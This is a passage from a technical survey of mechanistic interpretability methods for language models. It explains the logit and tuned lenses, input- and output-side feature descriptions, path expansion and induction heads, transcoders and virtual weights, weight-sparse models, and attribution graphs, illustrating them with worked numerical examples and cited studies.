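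Belrose and colleagues showed that the assumption can fail badly. On a sample text, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token in more than half the layers was often the input token instead of a plausible next one. The lens also systematically favored some tokens. Averaged over many texts, its probabilities for GPT-Neo-2.7B differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits. Belrose and colleagues found a likely cause in the residual stream, whose pattern of variation drifts from layer to layer and which has a few coordinates with very large values at some layers but not others.

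Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a translation before the unembedding:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b)

The researchers train a separate matrix A and vector b for each layer to make the lens's prediction match the model's final one. The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted the output better in every model family they tested. They also removed the directions that most influenced the lens's predictions and found that these tended to influence the model's predictions too.

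Because the translation is trained to match the final prediction, it can learn what later layers usually do with a direction as well as where the direction points. The result is then no longer a direct effect, which is a drawback when the aim is to describe a single link. The result also depends on the training text. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted several Jacobian lenses to the same model, changing only the language of the training text. Jacobian lenses are a newer type that also learns a translation from text. At one layer of Ministral-3-8B, lenses fitted on English and on Chinese gave different top tokens on every prompt, while lenses refitted on the same language did so on at most 10% of prompts. A token read through a fitted lens is therefore a weaker observation than an output logit, because a lens fitted on a different corpus could give a different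 token for the same internal state.

He and colleagues also looked for what such conflicting readings have in common by training a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix. The autoencoder expresses each token's unembedding as a sum of directions it shares with related tokens. At one layer of Qwen3.5-9B, the same direction contributed most to the top token of an English lens and a German lens on 81% of prompts. The method also separates senses of a word that share one unembedding. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens scored "bug" 20.37 above "insect" in Qwen3.5-2B, and the largest contributions came from directions for words about software defects. These directions do not qualify as endpoints because they come from another trained dictionary, but they can help a researcher choose a group of tokens as the endpoint where a single token would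 be arbitrary.

### What activates a feature and what it promotes

A ranked list from the weights is one of several ways to describe a feature in words. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three, using a language model to write a description from each kind of evidence:

- **MaxAct** uses the texts on which the feature fires most strongly.
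- **VocabProj** uses the top and bottom tokens from the output-side multiplication.
- **TokenChange** amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and uses the tokens whose logits change most.

The researchers tested descriptions of thousands of dictionary features from Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, as well as neurons from a version of Llama, against both the features' inputs and their outputs. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first group had the higher average activation, which is a lenient standard. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model generated text, then did the same with two random features. A judge model chose which of the three sets of text fitted the description, so guessing would succeed a third of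 the time.

MaxAct did better on the input test, and the two output-based methods did better on the output test, often by wide margins (up to 15 to 30 points). Combining all three kinds of evidence beat any one of them in nearly every setting. For example, one feature fires on sentences about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it makes the model mention war. Either observation alone is misleading, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

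The output-side list can also help find inputs that activate a feature when none have been observed. Some features are called dead because they never fire on the texts used to study them, so there are no example texts to show what activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead features from Gemma-2 and built prompts from their output-based descriptions and tokens. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in MLP layers. In most of the successes, the prompt was just a start-of-text marker and one token.

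Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature an input score and an output score. They computed the top 20 tokens of the output-side list for 100 features per layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. A feature's input score is the fraction of its most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," amplified the feature, and measured how probable the highest-ranked token from the list became.

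Features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. A layer 8 feature whose list began with "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model mostly repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature whose list began with "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

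The "primary" feature also shows a weakness of the input score, which uses the unembedding to identify what a feature detects. This works in Gemma-2 because the model uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. Liu and Deng ran both multiplications on Gemma-2 and on Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate matrices. They counted a list as coherent if its top tokens were spelled alike, had similar embeddings, and stood out clearly from the rest. In Gemma-2, about a quarter of features on average had coherent output-side lists, most often in the early and late layers. In Llama, almost no output-side lists were coherent in the early layers, but over half were in the last. Llama's input-side lists were often coherent in the early layers and almost never after the first third of the network. The coherent "output" lists in Gemma's early layers are therefore probably lists of input tokens. In a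 model with separate matrices, a researcher who skipped the input-side multiplication would conclude that early features are unreadable.

A coherent output-side list predicts the effect of removing the feature. Liu and Deng chose up to 100 features with coherent lists at each of 16 layers in Gemma-2-9B and Llama, and set each feature to zero on the text that activates it most strongly. The median change in the logit of the feature's top token was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a feature of similar size with an incoherent list, on the same text, changed that logit by at most 0.13. The percentage of lists that are coherent is less certain, because it depends on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose. Gemma's average ranged from 10% to 50% as the cutoffs varied, but the pattern across layers stayed the same.

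### Why a feature needs two descriptions

A feature's input and output descriptions often differ, so one is often not enough. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the MaxAct (input) and VocabProj (output) descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 features for which both had passed their tests. They judged 41% of the pairs similar. In 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input one. In another 23%, the two covered different aspects and together gave a fuller account, and in the remaining 13% they had no clear relation.

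Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, found less agreement with a more thorough method. An AI agent proposed a description for each end of a feature, tested both, and revised them for up to ten rounds. Of 215 Gemma-2-2B features with well-supported descriptions at both ends, 29% had the same meaning at each end. In 64%, the meanings differed but were related, as with a feature that fires on "tourism" and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". The researchers could not establish a connection for the remaining 7%, including a feature that fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". A language model helped sort the pairs, and the boundary between "same" and "related" is a matter of judgment, so the exact shares are less reliable than the finding that most pairs differ.

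A feature like the one for "progress" is awkward to describe with a single name. A relational description can state both links, since they do not need to have a common meaning.

The difference matters most when people choose features in order to change a model's behavior. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that knowing when a feature is active does not, in general, determine its effect on the output. They tried to predict whether removing a feature would raise or lower an output measure. Predictions from linear probes, which learn how activations vary with behavior, were right in 17 to 35% of cases, worse than chance. Predictions from the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in the feature, were right in 91 to 97%.

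Arad and colleagues report a similar benefit from checking the output end. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering models toward a concept, they discarded features with low output scores and scored two to three times as high as the published results for sparse autoencoders. Filtering explains only part of that gain, because their own unfiltered rerun already beat the published results. Filtering raised the rerun's score from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, but only from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31.

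Labeling methods have started to use evidence from both the input and the output. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) gives the labeling model ten texts that activate the feature, half of them chosen at random, and the tokens from the feature's output-side list. It also gives the depth of the feature's layer as a hint about which side to trust, but instructs the model to let the output-side evidence override that hint.

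### Features in the middle layers

Neither multiplication is very informative for most features in the middle of a network. Arad and colleagues found low input and output scores there. Liu and Deng found coherent lists for under 1% of features on either side at layer 11 of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) calls the logit lens's failure at middle layers well documented, and the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) names the assumption of shared coordinates as the method's main limitation. But mismatched coordinates are only one possible cause, and the others need different remedies.

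A middle-layer feature's input comes mostly from the outputs of earlier layers. Suppose a feature fires on "bat" after "cave" but not after "cricket". The difference comes from the earlier word, through attention. The input score misses it because the embedding of "bat" contributes the same amount in both cases. The same problem affects any feature for a word that is split into several tokens.

On the output side, a feature may act mainly through later layers. Liu and Deng multiplied decoder vectors by the next attention layer's query and key matrices, which determine how much each position attends to the others. They then removed the features that this calculation predicted would strongly affect attention. For features that act through the queries, removal changed the relevant attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparable feature did. Such a feature can be important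 to the model without directly raising the logits of any coherent set of tokens.

A translation such as the tuned lens can correct for a change of coordinates, but it cannot create a direct link where none exists. An incoherent list may accurately reflect that a feature has no simple direct effect on the logits. To describe such a feature, a researcher has to include the components between it and the endpoint, either by multiplying through their weights or by running the model.

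Liu and colleagues take the second approach at both ends. On the input side, their agent places every token of the vocabulary in a very short prompt, runs the model up to the feature's layer, and records the activation. The result includes the effect of the earlier layers, which the multiplication leaves out. For a single feature, this method processes 87% fewer tokens than a search through a large body of text, and its descriptions scored almost as well (88.5% against 91.4%) on a test of whether they predict when the feature fires. It can still miss a feature that needs a longer context, although the agent can change the prompt and try again.

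On the output side, the agent amplifies the feature in texts that already activate it and records which logits rise and fall. Descriptions are scored on how much of the rise they account for, with a penalty for including tokens whose logits fall. The agent's descriptions scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. The agent's repeated revisions probably explain part of that gap, since TokenChange gets only one attempt.

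Measurements like these give a feature's total effect, which combines every route from the feature to the output, including any compensation by later layers. They show that a feature raises "Malibu" but not how, so a description still needs the links between the feature and the output. The total effect can also vary with the text. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Some features that were easy to interpret and affected the output had no consistent direction of effect. For these features, a single list of promoted tokens is an average over contexts, so an accurate description has to specify the contexts in which each link holds.

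## Extending the description through the model's weights

The entries of a weight matrix in the middle of a model refer to coordinates of the residual stream, which mean nothing to a reader. Elhage and colleagues observed that weights become readable if one multiplies them together until both ends of the product are tokens. The method that links one feature to tokens therefore also works through several components in a row.

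The simplest case is a model with no layers, which embeds the current token and immediately unembeds it. Its whole behavior is the table W_E W_U, which has a row for each input token and a column for each possible next token. (Elhage and colleagues write W_U W_E because they treat vectors as columns.) Such a model can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every larger transformer also contains this table, called the direct path, which often helps with word pairs that more general rules of grammar don't cover.

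### Path expansion

Now add one layer of attention heads but no MLP. If we ignore normalization, the logits at position i are

logits_i = e_i W_U + Σ_h Σ_j a^h_ij e_j W^h_OV W_U

where e_j is the embedding of the token at position j, and a^h_ij is the weight that head h gives to position j. This rewriting is called path expansion, because every term follows one path from an input token to the logits.

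Each head then comes down to two tables of tokens against tokens. Its OV circuit, W_E W_OV W_U, gives the change in every logit if the head attends to a particular token. Its QK circuit, W_E W_QK W_Eᵀ, gives the score for attending from one token to another, and a softmax over the scores produces the weights a_ij. (Information about position adds further terms.)

Suppose the text so far is "keep that in". At "in", a head's QK circuit gives a score of 3 for "keep" and 0 for "that" and "in". The softmax gives "keep" a weight of e³/(e³ + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.91. If the OV circuit has an entry of 2 from "keep" to "mind", and 0 from the other two tokens, the head raises the logit for "mind" by about 1.8. Elhage and colleagues call such a pattern a skip-trigram, since it involves three tokens with a gap after the first. The relational description is that there is a head H that attends from "in" to "keep",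 and "keep" raises the logit for "mind" through H.

Splitting the pattern into two tables also produces unwanted predictions. The OV circuit does not depend on the attending token, so a head that raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues found many such "bugs" in real one-layer models. Other terms can offset them; for example, the direct path can lower "bay" after "in".

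Attention scores have the same ambiguity as logits, so a score of 3 means little without the scores of the competing tokens. A zero in one head's table can also mislead, because another head may already do the same job.

The larger problem is that, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one expanded OV circuit is a table with 2.5 billion entries. A researcher can search for the largest entries, which is how Elhage and colleagues found that "Israel … K" raises the logit of "nes" (as in Knesset, the Israeli parliament). To summarize a whole table, they looked for positive eigenvalues, which correspond to combinations of tokens that raise their own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly copy tokens from earlier in the text. The measure is imperfect because a table with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

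### Two layers and the induction head

With a second layer of heads, the expansion also contains products of heads. If we record the attention patterns on a text and hold them fixed, a signal can skip each layer or pass through one of its 12 heads. That makes 13 options per layer and 13² = 169 paths. One is the direct path, 24 go through a single head, and 144 go through a head in each layer. These 144 pairs behave like extra heads. For example, if both heads in a pair fetch the previous token, the pair fetches the token two places back. With 12 such layers there are 13¹², or about 2.3 × 10¹³, paths, which is too many to inspect. Many may contribute little, though, as the two-head paths did in the small model that Elhage and colleagues studied.

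Holding the attention patterns fixed also hides how they arise. A second-layer head computes its scores from a residual stream that already includes the first layer's output, so each score expands into 13 terms for the attending position and 13 for the attended one. In small two-layer models, the most important use of these terms is in induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

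Consider the text "Michael Jordan scored, and then Michael". A first-layer head P attends from every token to the one before it, so at the first "Jordan" it adds information about "Michael" to the stream. A second-layer head H then scores each earlier position j from the current position i, and one term of the score is

e_i W_QK (e_{j−1} W^P_OV)ᵀ

which compares the current token with the token before position j. If the term is large when the two tokens are the same, H attends from the second "Michael" to "Jordan". Its OV circuit copies what it attends to, so it raises the logit for "Jordan". Without names, the description is:

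There are heads P and H such that P attends to the previous position, H attends from a token to any position where P has brought in the same token, and H raises the logit for the token at that position.

The description of H mentions P, and the description of P mentions only positions. Tokens alone would not be enough to describe H, because an attention map shows H attending to "Jordan", but nothing about "Jordan" itself explains why.

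Elhage and colleagues tested the account on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions. They also multiplied out the matching term and the OV circuit for each induction head and found strongly positive eigenvalues in both, as the account predicts. A later correction reported that a bug had hidden some of the connections between heads, and that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The description above is therefore the minimal version of the mechanism, not a complete account of each head.

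### Crossing the MLP layers

Path expansion works because, once the attention patterns are fixed, every remaining step is linear. MLP layers are nonlinear, and they hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Suppose a neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, or 0 if it doesn't, and that "Michael" and "Jordan" each contribute 0.8 to the input. Either token alone produces 0, but together they produce 0.6, so the output can't be written as a sum of one separate term per token.

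One could end each path at a neuron and start a new one there, but dictionary features are usually spread over many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that a link between sparse autoencoder features on either side of an MLP can therefore be measured only on particular inputs. An experiment on one text might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but it would not show whether English surnames also activate that later feature, or whether Polish surnames activate it in other texts.

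A transcoder replaces the MLP with features whose links have a fixed part. If feature s has activation z_s and decoder vector dec_s, and a later feature t has encoder vector enc_t, the contribution of s to t at the same position is

z_s (dec_s · enc_t)

The first factor depends on the text, but the second, the virtual weight V_st = dec_s · enc_t, does not. If a head carries the signal from position j to position i, the contribution is a_ij z_s (dec_s W_OV · enc_t), which again has a fixed part. In the cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues, a feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, so the virtual weight uses the sum of those that come before t:

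V_st = (Σ_ℓ dec_s^ℓ) · enc_t, with ℓ running from the layer of s to the layer just before t

The links between transcoder features are linear, but each feature still applies a nonlinear threshold. If X feeds Y and Y feeds Z, one cannot multiply the two virtual weights to get the effect of X on Z, because Y may stay below its threshold. The description of a chain therefore needs a separate clause for each link.

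Dunefsky and colleagues followed one such chain from tokens to logits in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model has to continue with a number above 37. They selected the layer 10 MLP features that varied most over 100 such prompts, then used the weights to find which features of the first MLP feed them through a particular head in layer 9. The strongest connections led to features with two-digit numbers among their top tokens, although only 100 of the model's 50,000 or so tokens are two-digit numbers. The three layer 10 features that varied most respond to certain ranges of years and raise the logits for later years. The researchers traced these links using the weights, but they needed activations to choose the features and the head.

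They also tried to identify what a layer 8 feature detects without reading any text that activates it. From one hidden example, they traced the feature's inputs back to early features whose top tokens were semicolons, years and an opening parenthesis. Another input came from a layer 6 feature, which the weights connected to two first-layer features, one with top tokens such as "kowski" and "chenko" and the other with English surnames such as "Hawkins". The researchers guessed that the layer 8 feature fires on semicolons between citations, and the hidden texts confirmed this, with examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". The result supports describing features through chains that end in tokens, but it comes from a handful of case studies.

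The reliability of a virtual weight depends on how closely the transcoder's vectors match the model's own. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) measured this match in a five-layer model whose true vectors are known. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight can be active at once, so the layer's output is a sum of eight known vectors. On average, the closest transcoder vector had a cosine similarity of 0.709 to the true one, compared with 0.465 for a sparse autoencoder. In 256 dimensions, 0.709 is far better than chance, but it corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so individual links could still have large errors.

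Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps that the model takes, because their features can write to every later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy model that computes logical functions, where the transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same outputs. A chain read from such a transcoder may therefore be shorter than the model's actual chain.

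Some researchers avoid dictionaries. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace circuits through the model's own neurons. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, read logical operations from the signs of the weights. In their scheme, a network computes "A and B" on a small set of neurons, and the operation is recognizable because A and B both have positive weights to that set. They fully described some networks this way, but mostly networks with a single hidden layer that they had trained on logical formulas.

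### Interference

If we rank a feature's links by virtual weight, most of the top entries may be irrelevant. Ameisen and colleagues ranked the links of a feature that promotes the names of games in their 18-layer model, and many of the strongest had no clear relation to games. They attribute this to interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so every feature has some virtual weight to every later one, even if the two are never active together. In that case the connection never affects what the model does, so training applies no pressure to remove it.

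In 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 is typically about 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016. Among 10 million random vectors, roughly 7,000 would have a dot product above 0.05 with any given feature by chance, so a real link of that strength would not stand out. Trained features are not random, but they are similarly crowded.

One of two remedies Ameisen and colleagues tried was to consider only features that are active in a narrow domain. They took 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features active on at least 10 of them. Most of the remaining virtual weights made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 directly promotes answers that end in 5.

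The other remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA_st = V_st × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and the target, and E is the average over a large body of text. Suppose the target's activations on four tokens are 2, 0, 2 and 0, which average 1, and that it has three possible sources:

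| Source | Activations on the four tokens | Virtual weight | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0, 1, 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0, 4, 0, 4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0.03 | 0.6 |

B has by far the largest virtual weight but is never active at the same time as the target, so TWERA removes it. For the game feature, reordering the links by TWERA removed many unrelated ones and kept sensible ones, such as one to an ultimate frisbee feature.

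Besides filtering out interference, TWERA can promote links that the weights barely support, a fault that Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. Source C, for example, has a tiny virtual weight but ranks first because it is always strongly active. TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If B's virtual weight were −0.9, B might be what keeps the target inactive on the second and fourth tokens, but its TWERA would still be 0. Finally, the measure leaves out links that pass through attention heads.

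Both remedies make the description depend on a choice of text. A virtual weight is the same for every input, but a TWERA value depends on the text used to compute its averages. The discarded links remain in the transcoder's weights, and one could still have an effect on an unusual text that activates both of the features it connects. A description should therefore specify the text used for its averages, much as it should specify the token against which it measures a logit.

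### Models trained to have few connections

Interference would be a smaller problem if most weights were exactly zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models this way at OpenAI, setting all but the largest entries of each weight matrix, including the embeddings, to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so a researcher can list all its connections.

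The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest set of components that could do the task with every other component held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well.

Their clearest example closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on both kinds of opening quote, and another is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron to decide where to attend and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it raises the logit for the matching quote. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Without names, it becomes:

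There are neurons X and Y and an attention head H that satisfy these relations. X is positive on both opening quotes, while Y is positive on the double quote and negative on the single quote. H attends to positions where X is active and carries Y's value to the last position. There, a positive value raises the double quote's logit relative to the single quote's, and a negative value lowers it.

The main components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that one could find the circuit from the weights alone, without knowing the task. They are less hopeful about harder tasks. The components that track whether a variable is a set or a string have 100 connections, and those that count nested brackets have 283, plus another 1,217 through parts the simplified account leaves out.

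After reading the connections, someone still has to decide which ones matter. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment on simple English stories and again found that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the search for the smallest circuit also succeeded on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes gave more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for similar performance on the sensible version with "he" and "she". Some nodes also changed roles. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names once the search had removed the other nodes. Drori attributes these problems to the search method, not the sparse training. The weights along a chain selected this way are real, but the full model may use a different chain.

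In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) describe individual weights without choosing a task. They set a single weight to zero, record where in a body of text the predictions change, and have a language model write a short program that identifies those places from the surrounding tokens. The program counts as a description only if it also works on new text. By their strictest test, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had such a description, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. The cleanest comparison is between 9.6% and 1.5%, because those two models have the same architecture and training text. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights had no short description in terms of tokens.

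Sparse training also requires much more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much as a dense one of similar ability. In their November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues still describe keeping such models interpretable as challenging beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, which is far below the size of commercial models.

An option that takes less compute is to make an existing model's weights sparse after training. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a weight matrix as the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros, so each unit between them reads from and writes to only a few coordinates. When they replaced a single MLP matrix, the method stayed as close to the original model as a transcoder did, with less than 1% of the data, and generally gave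 circuits with fewer connections. They tested it on models up to Qwen3.5-27B, and in GPT-2 small they replaced all the attention and MLP matrices at once. The embeddings and unembeddings stay dense, however, so a unit that reads even one coordinate of the residual stream has some connection to nearly every token. A researcher who wants to end a chain at the embeddings or unembeddings has to decide which of those connections to count.

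## Tracing a feature to tokens and logits on a single prompt

Most features are inactive on any one prompt, and inactive features contribute nothing to other features or to the logits. Studying a single prompt therefore removes most of the interference. Ameisen and colleagues do this with an attribution graph, a map of which tokens and features contributed to which features and logits while the model processed one text. The graph covers only that text. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes these graphs as "execution traces", which can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

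### Building the graph

The work begins with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to the MLP outputs of their own layer and every later one. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} z_k D_{k→ℓ}

where z_k lists the activations of the features at layer k, and the rows of D_{k→ℓ} are the decoder vectors with which those features write to layer ℓ. Training works as it does for other transcoders, but adds up the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and the real output y_ℓ over all layers. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku the error was 21.7%.

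Replacing every MLP output with ŷ_ℓ gives the replacement model. Each layer's error changes the next layer's input, so errors accumulate, which helps explain why this model matched the original's top prediction on only half of the test prompts. Because the replacement model often predicts a different token, it can't explain why the original predicted the one it did.

The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ at every layer and position, and add it back as a constant. If an MLP's output is (1.0, 2.0) and the transcoder's estimate is (0.9, 1.7), the correction is (0.1, 0.3). They also hold the attention weights and normalization denominators at their values from the original run. On this prompt, the local replacement model matches the original exactly, in both its logits and its internal activity.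 The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

The graph of the local replacement model has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the logits of likely next tokens, and error nodes. An error node represents the correction at one layer and position. It has edges to later nodes but no incoming edges, because the graph does not explain where the correction came from.

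The edge from a source s to a target t has the strength z_s w_st, the source's activation times a virtual weight. With attention and normalization fixed, everything that happens between two features is addition or multiplication by fixed matrices. Let p_s be the vector that one unit of s delivers to the residual stream where t reads it, summed over every route through the stream and the attention heads. (Embeddings and error nodes count as having an activation of 1.) The stream there is the sum of all these deliveries, and t takes its dot product with the encoder vector enc_t, so

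input to t = (Σ_s z_s p_s) · enc_t = Σ_s z_s (p_s · enc_t) = Σ_s z_s w_st

A feature's input is therefore exactly the sum of its incoming edges. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had observed that transcoders and fixed attention make the graph for a given input linear, without approximating any nonlinear function. The part of w_st that bypasses the attention heads is the virtual weight V_st, computed from the transcoder's weights. The rest depends on the heads' attention patterns on this prompt.

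The feature still applies its threshold to the sum, so an edge gives the source's contribution to that sum, which can differ from the effect of removing the source. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1 receives 2.0 from a token, 0.8 and −0.5 from two other features, and 0.2 from an error node. The sum is above the threshold, so the activation equals the sum, 2.5. Without the token, the sum would be 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the activation would fall to 0, a drop of 2.5 instead of 2.0.

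Edges into a logit work the same way, with the token's unembedding in place of the encoder vector. An edge to a single logit is ambiguous, since a feature that raises every logit equally gets a strong edge to each. With the open-source library presented in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), users can avoid this by tracing back from the difference between two logits. The method also works outside language models, though the endpoints may be harder to interpret. In the image generators studied in *DifFRACT* (2026), some chains end at patches of a noisy image instead of tokens.

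### How much of the influence comes from tokens

An edge covers one link. To find how much a token matters through all its chains, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total going into its target, so that each node's incoming shares add up to 1. If the matrix A holds these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source, then A² holds the strengths of all two-link chains, A³ those of all three-link chains, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

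B = A + A² + A³ + ⋯ = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The sum ends by itself, because edges only run forward through the model.

A simple example graph has one token, one feature, one error node and one logit. The logit takes 0.3 of its input from the token and 0.7 from the feature. The feature takes 0.6 of its input from the token and 0.4 from the error node.

| Chain, traced back from the logit | Links | Strength |
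|---|---|---|
| Logit ← token | 1 | 0.3 |
| Logit ← feature ← token | 2 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| Logit ← feature ← error node | 2 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |

The token's influence on the logit is 0.3 + 0.42 = 0.72, and the error node's is 0.28. The token's chains have a mean length of (0.3 × 1 + 0.42 × 2) / 0.72 ≈ 1.6 links. Traced back from the logit, the error node's chains never reach an input endpoint. They stop at a vector that no token or feature accounts for, so a relational description cannot describe it.

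Taking absolute values discards the direction of each effect. If the feature lowered the logit instead of raising it, the table would be the same, even though the token's two chains would then have opposite effects. Influence measures how much of the computation runs through a node, so describing an effect as "raises" or "lowers" requires the signs of the original edges.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines two scores that summarize how much of a graph the features explain. The replacement score is the total influence of the tokens on the logit, which is 0.72 in the example. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the logit. Here the logit has a share of 1 and a weight of 1, and the feature has a share of 0.6 and a weight of 0.7, so the score is (1 × 1 + 0.6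 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.84. Replacement counts only chains that reach a token, while completeness also counts chains that features explain most of the way.

Ameisen and colleagues report scores for two representative graphs of a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". One graph uses the cross-layer transcoder, and the other uses ordinary transcoders trained separately for each layer, with the same total number of features.

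| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders have nearly the same completeness, but their replacement scores differ widely because errors compound along a chain. If every node takes 80% of its input from tokens and features, 64% of the influence is still free of error after two links and only 41% after four. Per-layer transcoders tend to produce longer chains, in which similar features activate one another layer after layer, while a cross-layer feature can write to all those layers directly.

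However, the shorter chain may not match the model's own computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrated this problem in a toy model. A longer version on LessWrong adds preliminary evidence from real language models, where the two kinds of transcoder sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behavior. A high replacement score therefore shows that the chains reach tokens but doesn't establish that the model uses them.

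Scores from 2026 are similar or somewhat higher. Zhuo and colleagues trained four kinds of cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B and averaged their scores over 100 prompts, leaving out those with easily predicted answers. The best version scored 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness. It has a fixed number of active features per token, but how they are divided among the layers is learned in training. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The models and prompts differ, so the transcoders can't be ranked by these scores.

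The errors are largest in the middle layers, where features are hardest to name and most need a relational description. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer the same number of active features, the transcoder failed to reconstruct 5 to 12% of the variation in the MLP outputs of the first few layers, but over 40% in layers 15 to 19 of 36. Training the transcoder to match the model's final predictions may not help. Lindsey and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 and brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

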